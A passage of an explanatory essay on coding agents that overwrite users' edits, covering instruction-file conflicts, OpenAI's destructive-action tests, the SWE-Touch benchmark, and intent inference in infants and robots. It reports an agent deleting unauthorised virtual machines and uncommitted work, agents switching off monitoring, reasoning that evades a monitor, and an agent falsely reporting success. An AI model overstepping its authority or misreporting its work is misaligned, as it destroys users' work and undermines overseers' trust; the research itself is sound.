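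The study is small and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Most participants were new to such agents, and the researchers had asked them to use the agent for all their tasks and make only small changes by hand. Kumar and colleagues did not count reversals, but their observations show that people may avoid simultaneous edits by giving up their turn. Doing so wouldn't have helped the developer with the slow server, because she changed her timeout while the agent was idle.

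### When the instruction file is out of date

An agent can also read the current code correctly and still treat it as a mistake because it conflicts with an instruction file. Xu and Wu measured this in October 2026 using the 40 Python projects described earlier, in which the code and the instruction file did not match.

Each project had three to eight working modules, and adding the new feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as printing messages or sending them to a log. Xu and Wu used 16 kinds of choice, each in both directions, so the file's convention was printing in some projects and logging in others. A model's general preference for logging therefore couldn't explain the overall result.

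Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, each did every project twice under two conditions, for a total of 320 runs. In one condition, the agents had no guidance on which source to prefer. In the other, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagreed, and to list the inconsistencies in its final reply.

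Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the outdated file, 4.2% matched the code, and the rest matched neither. With the sentence, 91.4% matched the code, a rise of 87.2 percentage points (95% interval 83.6 to 90.9).

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% |
| Codex CLI's choices that matched the code | 0.8% | 88.3% |
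| Codex CLI runs that rewrote existing code | 20 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Codex CLI runs that passed the tests | 78.8% | 100% |

In one of the 20 rewrites, Codex CLI replaced a structure called `Column` with plain text constants, as the file specified. The project's tests still imported `Column`, so they failed. Xu and Wu counted a run as a rewrite only if it removed at least 20 lines of existing code, so their figures would exclude a reversal as small as that of the developer's timeout.

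The agent resolved the same disagreement between the existing code and the instruction file in opposite ways, depending on which one it took as its reference. Without the sentence, it treated the code as the error, and with the sentence, it treated the instruction file as the error.

Outdated instruction files seem to be common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which teams never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them. They also found that the software company Supabase moved its code to version 19 of the React library, but an instruction file for agents still specified version 18 for another 13 days.

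### Why agents trust the file over the code

In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) found that agents followed a written standard over contradictory code in all 39 trials. To check that the agents weren't just choosing good practice, they then had the standard prescribe a worse practice than the one in the code. The agents still followed the standard. For example, they stored money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents.

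They then found that agents wrote the better form 100% of the time with a correct standard and 0% with an outdated one. With no standard, agents wrote it 33% of the time, even though the existing code showed the better form. Deleting an outdated file therefore helps, but it doesn't make agents follow the code. Their habits from training may supply a third reference state.

Mohammadi and colleagues did not settle why agents follow the written standard over the code. Xu and Wu attribute it to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the instruction file as instructions, and in Claude Code it adds that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". The code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Companies train models to prioritize instructions over tool output so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same training also gives an outdated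 line in an instruction file priority over the code.

This explanation is plausible, and Claude Code's emphatic wording can't fully explain the behavior, because Codex CLI doesn't add it and followed the file even more often. But the success of the extra sentence doesn't prove the explanation. The sentence is an instruction about this exact conflict, so a model that follows instructions would probably obey it whatever had made it prefer the file. A more direct test would put the outdated rule in an ordinary document that the agent has to open with a tool. If agents still followed the rule over the code, its priority as an instruction couldn't be the main reason they follow it.

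The sentence would also mislead agents when the instruction file is more current than the code. The experiment couldn't show this because its instruction file was always the outdated source. If a team decides to replace printing with logging and updates its instruction file first, agents that follow the sentence would keep printing.

It also wouldn't necessarily protect the developer's timeout. In Xu and Wu's projects, the existing code followed one convention throughout. If the other timeouts in her program are all 30 seconds, an agent could follow the sentence and still change her 90 seconds to 30.

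### Do agents learn that they work alone?

Some of these reversals might come from habits that agents learn in training. Coding agents learn partly by practising on programming tasks, where they earn a reward if the finished program passes its tests. If an agent always practises alone, the files change only when it changes them. It can safely rely on what it read earlier, and any unexpected difference is probably its own error. It also never loses a reward for deleting somebody else's work. According to the *single-writer hypothesis*, agents carry these habits into projects they share with people.

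Coding agents may revert their users' edits because they were trained in workspaces that nobody else changed, and there is some evidence for this. Guo and colleagues say that developers typically design and evaluate coding agents in such workspaces, and Tan and colleagues make a similar point about the most widely used tests. However, an agent's tests may differ from the tasks it was trained on. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which observed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits. This remedy fits the hypothesis, but it could work even if the problem had a different cause.

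Other findings fit less well with the idea that agents assume they are working alone. In the comparison of command-line agents described earlier, the models kept the other person's edit in all 99 valid runs, often by rereading the file first. An agent that assumed nobody else could change the file would have little reason to reread it. And in Mediratta and colleagues' experiment, agents overwrote more when they could see from the history that another agent had made the edits. Seeing this should have corrected them if their only error was to assume they were alone. They may instead have learned that everything in the workspace is there to serve their own task, which they could also learn from practicing alone.

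A simpler explanation is that language models tend to repeat text from their transcripts. The agent's transcript contains the 30 it wrote earlier, so it may copy that number when it rewrites the file. This could happen whether or not the model was ever trained on tasks without a user.

A company could test the hypothesis by saving copies of a model at several points during solitary practice and giving each copy the timeout task. If the hypothesis is right, later copies should revert the 90 more often than earlier ones.

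Outside researchers without access to the training could run a different test. They would compare sessions in which a file's timeout is 90 from the start with sessions in which a user changes it from 30 to 90 partway through. In both cases the agent would have to read the 90 before writing, to rule out a stale copy. The hypothesis and the copying explanation both predict more reversals when the change comes partway through, since copying requires a 30 in the transcript and only those sessions contain one. The researchers would therefore need a third group, in which the agent itself changes the 30 to 90 at the user's request. If agents kept that 90 but reverted the user's, copying alone couldn't explain the difference.

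## How often do agents overrule users' edits, and has training helped?

Users changed some of the code in 59% of the real sessions that Tan and colleagues analysed, but not all of those changes were at risk, since an edit is safe if the agent never reopens the file. To estimate how often agents reverse users' work, researchers would also need to know how often agents rewrite the lines a user has changed, and how often the user's version survives. The evidence on survival comes from tests with simulated users. OpenAI's test rewards agents for keeping users' edits. In SWE-Touch, Tan and colleagues' benchmark, the edits are wrong, and an agent usually has to overrule them to succeed.

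### Training against a simulated user

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a safety report on an earlier coding model, describes the same simulated-user training that the company later used for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was concerned that even simple requests such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run commands that delete data. During training, a second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and the agent earned a reward for not reverting them.

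To check the result, OpenAI built a test of *destructive action avoidance*, which measures how well a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is apparently the share of test runs in which the model succeeds. OpenAI has published these scores in several cards:

| Model | November 2025 card | April 2026 card | July 2026 card |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | | |
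| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 0.83 |

The failure rate fell from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 10% for GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement, but the table's three columns aren't on a single scale. No model appears in both the November and April columns, so there is no way to tell from the table whether the test was equally hard on both dates. GPT-5.5 appears in two columns with slightly different scores. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures come from recent versions of older models. For another set of tests, it says that changes in graders and datasets make scores from different cards hard to compare. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or a margin of error for the avoidance scores, so a difference of 0.02 may be noise.

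It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training against a simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.05 more than GPT-5.1-Codex, which had already scored 0.04 more than GPT-5-Codex. The largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained that model against a simulated user too, but the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had also added instructions to Codex CLI telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

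Instructions like these may have raised the scores. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra prompting meant to prevent overwriting, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting without that prompting. Sol, the largest, scored 0.83, and the smaller Terra and Luna scored 0.81 and 0.73.

OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra prompting when it scored 0.88 in the same table. If it did, Sol's training may have worked better than its lower score suggests, because Sol had less help from prompting. Testing one model with and without the simulated-user training, under the same instructions, would separate the effects of training and prompting, but these cards report no such test.

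An agent can avoid overwriting anything by doing nothing, so the GPT-5.6 card adds a stricter score that requires the agent to both preserve the user's changes and complete the task correctly. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. OpenAI made the tasks difficult and planted the edits to cause trouble, so these scores don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

Sol's two scores imply that it did the task correctly in about 53% of the runs in which it avoided overwriting the user's changes (0.44 divided by 0.83). Most of its failures on the stricter score therefore came from not doing the task correctly rather than from overwriting.

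### Undoing only the agent's own work

Leaving a user's edits alone is easier when the agent has no reason to remove anything. Suppose the agent has added a progress bar in several files, and the developer has meanwhile changed her timeout to 90 seconds. If she then asks the agent to take out the progress bar, it has to delete its own code without touching hers. Restoring the last commit would remove both the progress bar and her timeout change.

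OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind, using long and difficult runs:

| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

OpenAI doesn't define the two measures precisely. Judging by their names, "user work preserved" probably counts the runs in which the user's changes survived, and "perfect reversion" probably counts those in which the agent also removed all of its own changes.

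GPT-5.3-Codex preserved the user's work in only 8% of runs, even though OpenAI had trained it not to revert a simulated user's edits and it had scored 0.88 on avoidance. If it had learned to leave everything alone, it would have kept the user's changes but failed to remove its own. It may have learned not to revert edits in the middle of a task without learning to keep track of who made which edits.

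OpenAI then trained its agents to revert their own changes after long runs while protecting a simulated user's work. GPT-5.4 reverted its changes perfectly in 18% of runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 52%, but the share of runs that preserved the user's work rose only from 53% to 57%. The improvement was therefore mainly in how completely the agents removed their own changes, and GPT-5.5 still lost user work in 43% of runs.

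### Overreach in realistic work

A good score on planted edits doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI took records of its employees' coding sessions, had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though serious cases were rare for both.

In one case from OpenAI's internal use, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking. It shut down the programs running on them and forcibly deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might have been lost, and stopped only after the user objected.

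OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. These flags cover many kinds of behaviour, including deleting cloud data and switching off monitoring, so they don't give a rate of reverted edits.

In a separate test with office software such as email and project-management tools, the rate of destructive actions was 2.9% for Sol, the older model, and zero for Astra, the newer one. When OpenAI gave both models its usual instructions on when to ask for confirmation, the rate was zero for both.

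OpenAI also adapted its user-edit test to see whether a monitoring model could detect mishandled edits from an agent's written reasoning alone. Sol described its planned deletions and reversions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, which made them easier to catch. Astra's reasoning gave the monitor less evidence than Sol's, even when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. Astra may revert users' edits less often, but a monitor that reads only its reasoning is more likely to miss the reversions it still makes.

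### How SWE-Touch plants a wrong edit

OpenAI's scores cover only its own models. Tan and colleagues tested nine models from seven companies, though none from Google. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, starts with 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. Each task includes a reference solution and tests that fail until the problem is fixed.

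To find where an edit would matter, the researchers had three models attempt each task and recorded the lines that all three changed or, if there were none, the lines that all three read. A separate GPT-5.5 agent then wrote a small edit in or near those lines. The researchers instructed it to make the kind of mistake a confident developer might make, not obvious sabotage. The edits changed seven lines on average.

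In one task, a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, saves a renamed record type to the wrong database. The repair adds the name of the right database to one line. The simulated user's edit, just above that line, makes the function stop early unless it is using the default database. An agent can make the correct repair and still fail, because the repaired line never runs when it is needed.

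The researchers checked whether each edit alone left the task unsolved, whether the reference repair alone solved it, and whether the two together failed. In 150 tasks, the edit passed all three checks. In another 42, it changed the code so much that the reference repair no longer fitted. The researchers had no usable edit for the remaining eight, so the simulated user only sent messages.

During a run, after the agent reads or changes the relevant lines, the software inserts the edit and sends a message from the simulated user, written by the older model GPT-4o. It can do this up to three times, with the same edit each time. The user first asks the agent to build on her edit, then says that she has already checked the code, and finally insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting her work.

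Each model attempted the tasks three times on its own and three times with the conflicting edits:

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with conflicting edits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
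| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

Scores fell by an average of 7.7 points. A model's score when working alone poorly predicted how much it would lose. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when working alone but eighth with the edits.

Tan and colleagues also ran the test on two sets of longer tasks, where scores fell by an average of 4.9 and 3.4 points. Each set had only 25 tasks, and on one set several models solved almost nothing even when they worked alone, so their scores could not fall much.

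### Was it the interruption or the error?

To test whether any mid-task edit would disrupt an agent, the researchers gave seven of the models a helpful edit containing a small part of the correct repair. Average success fell by only 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points when the same models received conflicting edits. The helpful edit arrived only once and the conflicting one up to three times, but repetition doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a smaller experiment with four models, a single conflicting edit lowered average success by 4.0 points and three lowered it by 4.6.

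The same experiment separated the edits from the messages. With messages alone, average success rose by about one point. When the software changed the code without any message, average success fell by just over 4 points, nearly as much as with both. So the wrong code caused the drop, and telling the agent about the edit did not help it recover. These figures come from one run per model, and the effects varied between models.

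The simulated user's messages may have been less useful than a real user's. In the Django task, GLM 5.1 added the database name correctly but left the user's early stop in place. The simulated user praised the repair, then claimed it as her own in her next message. In a run with GPT-5.5 on another task, she argued that her edit was redundant and attributed it to the agent. A real user who knew which lines she had written would have given the agent a better chance of finding the conflict.

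### Keeping the edit, or replacing it badly

In the 526 failures that Tan and colleagues audited, the agent kept the user's wrong code 63.3% of the time, replaced it with something else that was wrong 13.9% of the time, and corrected only part of the problem 11.6% of the time.

The 63.3% is a share of failures, so it doesn't show how often agents accept users' edits in general. A second sample, with ten runs from each model and about half of them successful, gives a better idea. In 64 of the 90 runs, the agent removed the user's last edit, replaced it or otherwise worked against it, even though the user had just insisted that it stay. GPT-5.5 did so in nine of its ten runs. Of the 64 runs, 18 still failed.

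Models that challenged the user's code more often tended to have smaller drops in success rate. The researchers ranked the nine models by how often they revised or removed the edit in their failed runs, and by how much their success rate changed. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A correlation across only nine models can't show that challenging the edit caused the better results. A stronger model may be better both at spotting a wrong edit and at solving the task.

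Keeping the edit also doesn't always mean deferring to the user. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that the user's messages were a *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It said they had appeared in a command's output and it would ignore them. It then wrote the correct repair but never removed the user's code, which the software had inserted three times. All three copies were in the final file, but Claude's own check wrongly reported success.

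GPT-5.5 helped choose where the edits went, wrote them and classified the failures. It also lost the least of the nine models. The researchers hid the models' names from the classifier, but GPT-5.5 may still have recognised its own style of mistake more easily. Claude did almost as well without that possible advantage, so the advantage can't fully explain why a model resists the edits.

### Two tests with opposite rewards

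An agent that kept every user edit would get a perfect avoidance score from OpenAI and fail most of the tasks in SWE-Touch. An agent that removed every user edit would score zero on OpenAI's test, while in SWE-Touch it could do as well as if it had worked alone. (The researchers' checks rule out combining the wrong edit with the reference repair, but an agent might occasionally find another repair that works around it.)

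The same behavior can do well by one standard and badly by the other. Tan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 typically dealt with the conflicting edit by using Git commands to restore the earlier code or set the changes aside, and then rewriting the section. This helped it come first in SWE-Touch, but OpenAI trained its models not to revert a user's changes in this way.

The SWE-Touch results for helpful edits don't show whether agents kept those edits, because an agent could throw away the user's partial repair, write its own and still pass the tests. The fall of 0.1 points shows only that helpful edits did not stop agents from solving tasks.

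GPT-5.5 did well on both tests, so perhaps it can distinguish edits that break the task from edits that don't. But the tests used different software and different instructions, and OpenAI's planted edits may have been easy to work around. Giving one agent both good and bad edits in the same setting, and recording which ones it kept, would be a better test of its judgement.

The simulated user in SWE-Touch makes her edit deliberately, though it rests on a mistake. Under the definition used so far, an agent that removes the edit as an error makes a false correction, even if the tests then pass. This doesn't settle whether the agent should overrule her. She has also asked it to fix the bug, which it can't do while keeping her edit, so a human colleague would probably explain the conflict and let her choose.

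The agents in SWE-Touch had little chance to talk to the user about her edits. They worked by running commands, and the user spoke only when the software delivered an edit. GPT-4o, which played the user, could see the agent's recent actions and respond to an objection, but it was instructed to stay confident and never express uncertainty, so the user would not change her mind however well an agent explained the problem. The score depended only on the final code, so an agent earned nothing for telling the user that it had removed her edit.

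OpenAI's avoidance score gives no separate credit for asking the user, although the company has told its models to clarify conflicts. In SWE-Touch, an agent that stopped to ask and left the bug unfixed would fail. These scoring choices matter more as models ask more often. OpenAI's developer guidance says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and may stop when the user expected it to carry on.

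Both tests leave out other common situations. Most of the complaints on users' forums concern edits made between requests, but the simulated users in SWE-Touch and in OpenAI's training made their edits while the agent was working. Neither test distinguishes silent reversals from ones the agent announces. SWE-Touch would also not detect that an agent had reversed the developer's timeout unless one of the project's tests checked that number.

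The tests, as described, also don't include accidental edits. If the developer accidentally deletes the 0 from 30, an agent that has learned to preserve every user edit will keep the 3-second timeout, which would count as a success in OpenAI's test.

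## Can a system tell a deliberate change from a slip?

People can tell a deliberate change from a slip before they can talk much. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, tested 24 infants aged 18 months with a man they had just met. In one task, he seemed to drop a marker by accident and tried to reach it but couldn't. In the control version, he threw it down on purpose. The marker ended up on the floor both times, but infants handed it back significantly more often when he had dropped it.

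The researchers used ten tasks, each with a control version in which the man had no problem. In one task, a book slipped off a stack; in the control, he placed it beside the stack. In another, a spoon fell through a hole into a box; in the control, he threw it in. Each infant saw five tasks with a problem and five without, so 12 infants saw each version of a task. The infants helped significantly more often when the man had a problem in six of the ten tasks. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. They took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of their helping came in the first ten seconds, before he had looked at them or mentioned the problem.

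Three young chimpanzees raised by humans fetched objects 24 times in total when a keeper was reaching for them and three times when she wasn't, but they did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Later studies found the infants' pattern in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, according to the review *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*.

The experiment doesn't show which cue the infants used. The man reached for the marker after dropping it but only looked at it with a neutral face after throwing it, so the infants may have responded to the reaching rather than to the way the marker fell. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* accepts that infants can distinguish intentional from accidental behaviour, but argues that these controls can't show whether infants respond to an adult's need or only to his interest in the object.

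Either way, the evidence lay in what the man did before and after the marker landed. An agent that compares two versions of a file lacks that kind of evidence because it sees only the result of an edit. A test of coding agents could copy the infants' tasks by presenting the same edit after two different histories, one in which the user made it deliberately and one in which it was an accident.

### Putting numbers on intent

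Bayes' rule, which autocorrect uses to choose between words, can also weigh two explanations of an edit. Suppose that one in ten of the developer's edits is a slip. The agent finds her 90-second timeout, restores the 30, and she changes it to 90 again. Suppose also that a user repeats a deliberate change 90% of the time and a slip only 5% of the time, since few people hit the same wrong key twice. All these numbers are illustrative. The probability that her edit was a slip is now

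P(slip | repeated) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.005 / 0.815 ≈ 0.6%

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before she repeated the edit, the odds were 9 to 1 that she meant it. Repetition is 18 times as likely after a deliberate change as after a slip (0.9 divided by 0.05), so the odds become 162 to 1. With evidence this strong, the starting guess matters less. Even if half of her edits were slips, the repeated edit would have only about a 5% chance of being one.

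But the agent got this evidence by reversing her edit, which on these numbers was wrong nine times out of ten. It could have learned as much by asking her, without wrongly undoing a deliberate change.

If she doesn't repeat the edit, the evidence is much weaker. The chance of a slip rises from 10% to 51%, so the agent still can't tell whether it was right to restore the 30. The 51% figure also assumes she notices every reversal. If she notices only half of them, which is plausible when the agent doesn't announce them, the chance of a slip after no response is just 16%. A system that treats a user's silence as approval will often be wrong, especially if it didn't tell the user about the change.

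Repetition also can't distinguish a good decision from a mistake, because the developer who wrongly blames her server will type 90 again too.

### Other signals

A system can use other signals in the same way, by asking how much more likely each one is after a deliberate change than after a slip. All of them can mislead:

| Signal | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the same edit again | She meant it | A sticky key or a script can repeat an accident |
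| The user undoes her own edit at once | It was a slip | She may have been trying something out, or comparing two versions |
| The edit comes in the middle of fast typing elsewhere | It was a slip | Experienced programmers make deliberate edits quickly |
| The edit changes a single character | It was a slip | Many settings need only one character changed |
| The edit fits others she has made | She meant it | One careless search-and-replace can make the same wrong change everywhere |
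| She gives a reason | She meant it | The reason may be out of date, or copied from elsewhere with the code |

The size of an edit is a particularly poor guide in the timeout example. Deliberately changing 30 to 90 alters one character, and so does accidentally deleting the 0. Checking for consistency can also mislead, because a deliberate exception, such as one 90 among many 30s, is inconsistent too.

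The effect of an edit is another clue, but an edit that breaks something can still be deliberate. A 3-second timeout that makes every upload fail looks like a slip, but a developer may have set it temporarily to check that her program shows the right error message.

A program can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose a small edit is three times as likely after a slip as after a deliberate change, and so is a quick edit. If the two signals were independent, together they would favour a slip by 9 to 1. But small edits are usually quick, and if the signals always occurred together, the second would add nothing and the right factor would still be 3. A program that multiplies the factors anyway will overestimate the odds of a slip when an edit is both small and quick.

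### The indicator and the steering wheel

A lane-keeping system tracks the lane markings with a camera and steers the car back when it starts to cross one. The car's position doesn't show whether the driver is changing lanes or falling asleep, but drivers can signal a lane change in advance with the indicator, so these systems typically don't intervene when it is on.

The indicator is good evidence that a lane change is deliberate, because drivers rarely switch it on by accident just as they drift out of their lane. It also comes before the manoeuvre, so the system can use it to avoid a wrong correction. The lack of a signal is much weaker evidence of a slip, because many drivers change lanes without indicating, and someone swerving around a cyclist may not have time to.

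The driver can therefore also show what she wants by turning the wheel harder, because designers keep the system's steering weak enough for a person to overcome. At Nagoya, by contrast, the autopilots kept moving the stabiliser against the first officer's push. Force can also mislead, since a driver who has slumped over the wheel may press on it hard, while an alert one may hold it lightly. A system that yields to force will sometimes let a slip through, but a driver who is steering deliberately can always override it.

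### When a push is a correction

Robot arms that work beside people face the same problem, and researchers have treated it in more mathematical detail. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug to a table, and the person it is serving thinks it is holding the mug too high. She pushes the arm down. Most robots designed for such contact use *impedance control*, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path:

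motor effort = K · (planned position − actual position) + B · (planned speed − actual speed)

K sets the stiffness of the spring, and B sets the damping. The arm yields while she pushes, which keeps her safe. When she lets go, the spring pulls the arm back to the original height, so she has to keep pushing until the mug arrives. The planned path is the reference state, and her push is like the open window in the thermostat example.

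In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues proposed treating a person's push on the robot as evidence that its plan is wrong. Their robot scores each possible path by a few *features*, such as its length and how close it stays to the table. Each feature has a weight for how much it matters. The robot multiplies each feature's value by its weight and adds the results. This score is written θ · Φ(path), where θ is the list of weights and Φ(path) is the list of feature values along the path. Only the person knows the right weights.

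The robot first plans the path that scores best under its current weights. When someone pushes the arm, the software bends the rest of that path smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result as an estimate of the path she wants. It then compares the two paths and updates the weights:

new θ = old θ + α · (Φ(path she wants) − Φ(planned path))

Suppose the weight on staying close to the table starts at 0, and this feature is 0.2 on the planned path and 0.5 on the bent one. With α set to 1, the weight rises to 0.3. The robot replans with the new weight and keeps the mug lower after she lets go. It will also stay lower if it passes a second table, because its objective has changed.

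This rule approximates Bayes' rule. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that a person is more likely to push the arm towards a path that scores well under the weights she has in mind and stays close to the current plan. Treating pushes as disturbances amounts to assuming that her wishes don't affect how likely any given push is, so a push provides no evidence about them.

The constant α comes from the prior, a bell curve centred on the robot's starting weights. A small α makes the curve narrow, so the robot begins almost certain of its objective and learns little from each push. If α were zero, the robot would never learn and would behave exactly like the ordinary controller.

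### Does it work with people?

Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, tried both kinds of robot. The arm carried a cup and began each of the three tasks with the wrong objective, so it tilted the cup, carried it too high, or passed over a laptop. The researchers showed participants the path they wanted and asked them to make the arm follow it with as little pushing as possible.

The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact with the person, and it did the tasks better. Participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary controller. But they did not find it more predictable (4.7 against 4.9, not a significant difference). One participant said that after a hard push, it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode". A robot that learns from its user can therefore cause the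 sort of surprise that pilots report, because the same push may have a lasting effect on one occasion and not on another.

The study had only ten participants, all with technical backgrounds. More importantly, the robot was always wrong at first and the researchers had told people to correct it, so nearly every push was deliberate. The experiment can't show what would happen if someone walked into the arm. The update rule has no category for accidents, so the robot would learn from the collision as if it were a correction.

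### Corrections that are only partly deliberate

Even a deliberate push can contain a slip. Someone who pushes the cup down may also tilt it without meaning to, and the first update rule would then change the weight on the cup's angle too. The person would have to undo this with another push. In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018) addressed this by updating only one weight per correction. The robot works out which feature the push changed most, assumes the person meant to change that one, and ignores the rest.

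*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes both versions more fully. A simulated user whose corrections were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards her had to correct the original version during an average of 5.24 time steps, and the new one during 3.56. When the simulated user's corrections were perfect, the two versions performed identically.

They then tested both versions on 12 people. In the first task, the robot carried the cup too high but at the right angle, and in the second, both the height and the angle were wrong. The new version made fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants said they had less to undo. In the second task, it also ended with more accurate weights.

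When only the height was wrong, the new version was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at learning the right height. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people had to push. So ignoring the smaller effects of a correction protects what the user didn't mean to change, but it may also discard some of the change she intended.

The robot's rule wouldn't help the developer who types 900 instead of 90. The rule separates different features, but her intended change and her slip affect the same number.

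Both versions also assume that the robot already has the features that matter. Suppose it can account only for the table and the cup's angle, and someone pushes the robot away from a sleeping cat. It will attribute the push to one of those features, and may learn to carry cups higher. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) proposes that a robot should first estimate how well any of its possible objectives explains the push, and have less confidence in what it learns if none of them does. A coding agent could use the same check. If it can't find an explanation that fits an edit, the edit may be a slip, or the user may have information the agent lacks.

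### Telling a push from a bump

Other roboticists have the robot classify a contact as accidental or intended before choosing a response. Earlier methods relied on differences in frequency between the two, or on thresholds that engineers had to tune by hand. Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, instead trained two neural networks for the task.

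The system takes the forces on the robot's joints and subtracts those expected from the task itself, such as the resistance of a surface the robot is working on. The first network uses the remainder to detect whether a person is touching the arm. If so, the system locates the point of contact and estimates the force there, and the second network classifies the contact as intentional or accidental. Both networks use changes in the strength of the contact over time, but not its direction.

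The robot then responds to a person's touch in one of three ways. If she deliberately pushes its hand, it lets her guide the movement, on the assumption that she wants to correct the task. If she deliberately pushes another part of the arm, such as the elbow, it moves that part out of her way while the hand continues the task. If the contact is accidental, it backs away until she is safe.

The robot therefore doesn't return straight to its planned path after an accident, as it would after a disturbance under the ordinary controller. In the timeout example, an agent could likewise treat an edit as a probable slip without restoring the old number.

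The second network depends on its training data, which are recordings that the researchers made by touching the arm on purpose and by accident, then labelled. Real accidents are hard to arrange in a laboratory. A person who knows that a collision is coming may tense up or pull away sooner than someone who doesn't, and the network may learn that difference instead of the difference between deliberate and accidental contact.

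Besides judging whether a contact was intended, a robot has to work out what it touched. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) focuses on whether the arm has touched a person or an object, and warns that a robot may mistake a hard part of the body for an object and fail to take precautions.

The classification is possible because force sensors record the whole course of a contact. A text editor could record a similar history, including each keystroke, pause and undo, but an agent that receives only the final file doesn't have that history.

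### Working out a goal from a failed plan

A slip or a mistake is easier to recognise if you know what the person was trying to achieve. Many programs that infer goals assume that people act almost optimally, with some random error in each step. These programs do badly when someone pursues a sensible goal with a poor plan.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, wrote a program that infers people's goals on the assumption that they plan only a few steps ahead. They tested it on a maze in which a player wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one example, a player heading for the blue gem uses a key on the first door without noticing that there is a second door and that the other keys are now out of reach, so the blue gem can no longer be obtained. A method based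 on the assumption that people can always reach their goals would rule out the blue gem, but anyone watching can see that the player wanted it.

The program keeps many guesses at once, each with a goal and a short plan for reaching it. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and less to the others. When a plan runs out, the program works out the next few steps, as it assumes the player does. In the example, it settles on the blue gem as the player's goal when the player opens the first door.

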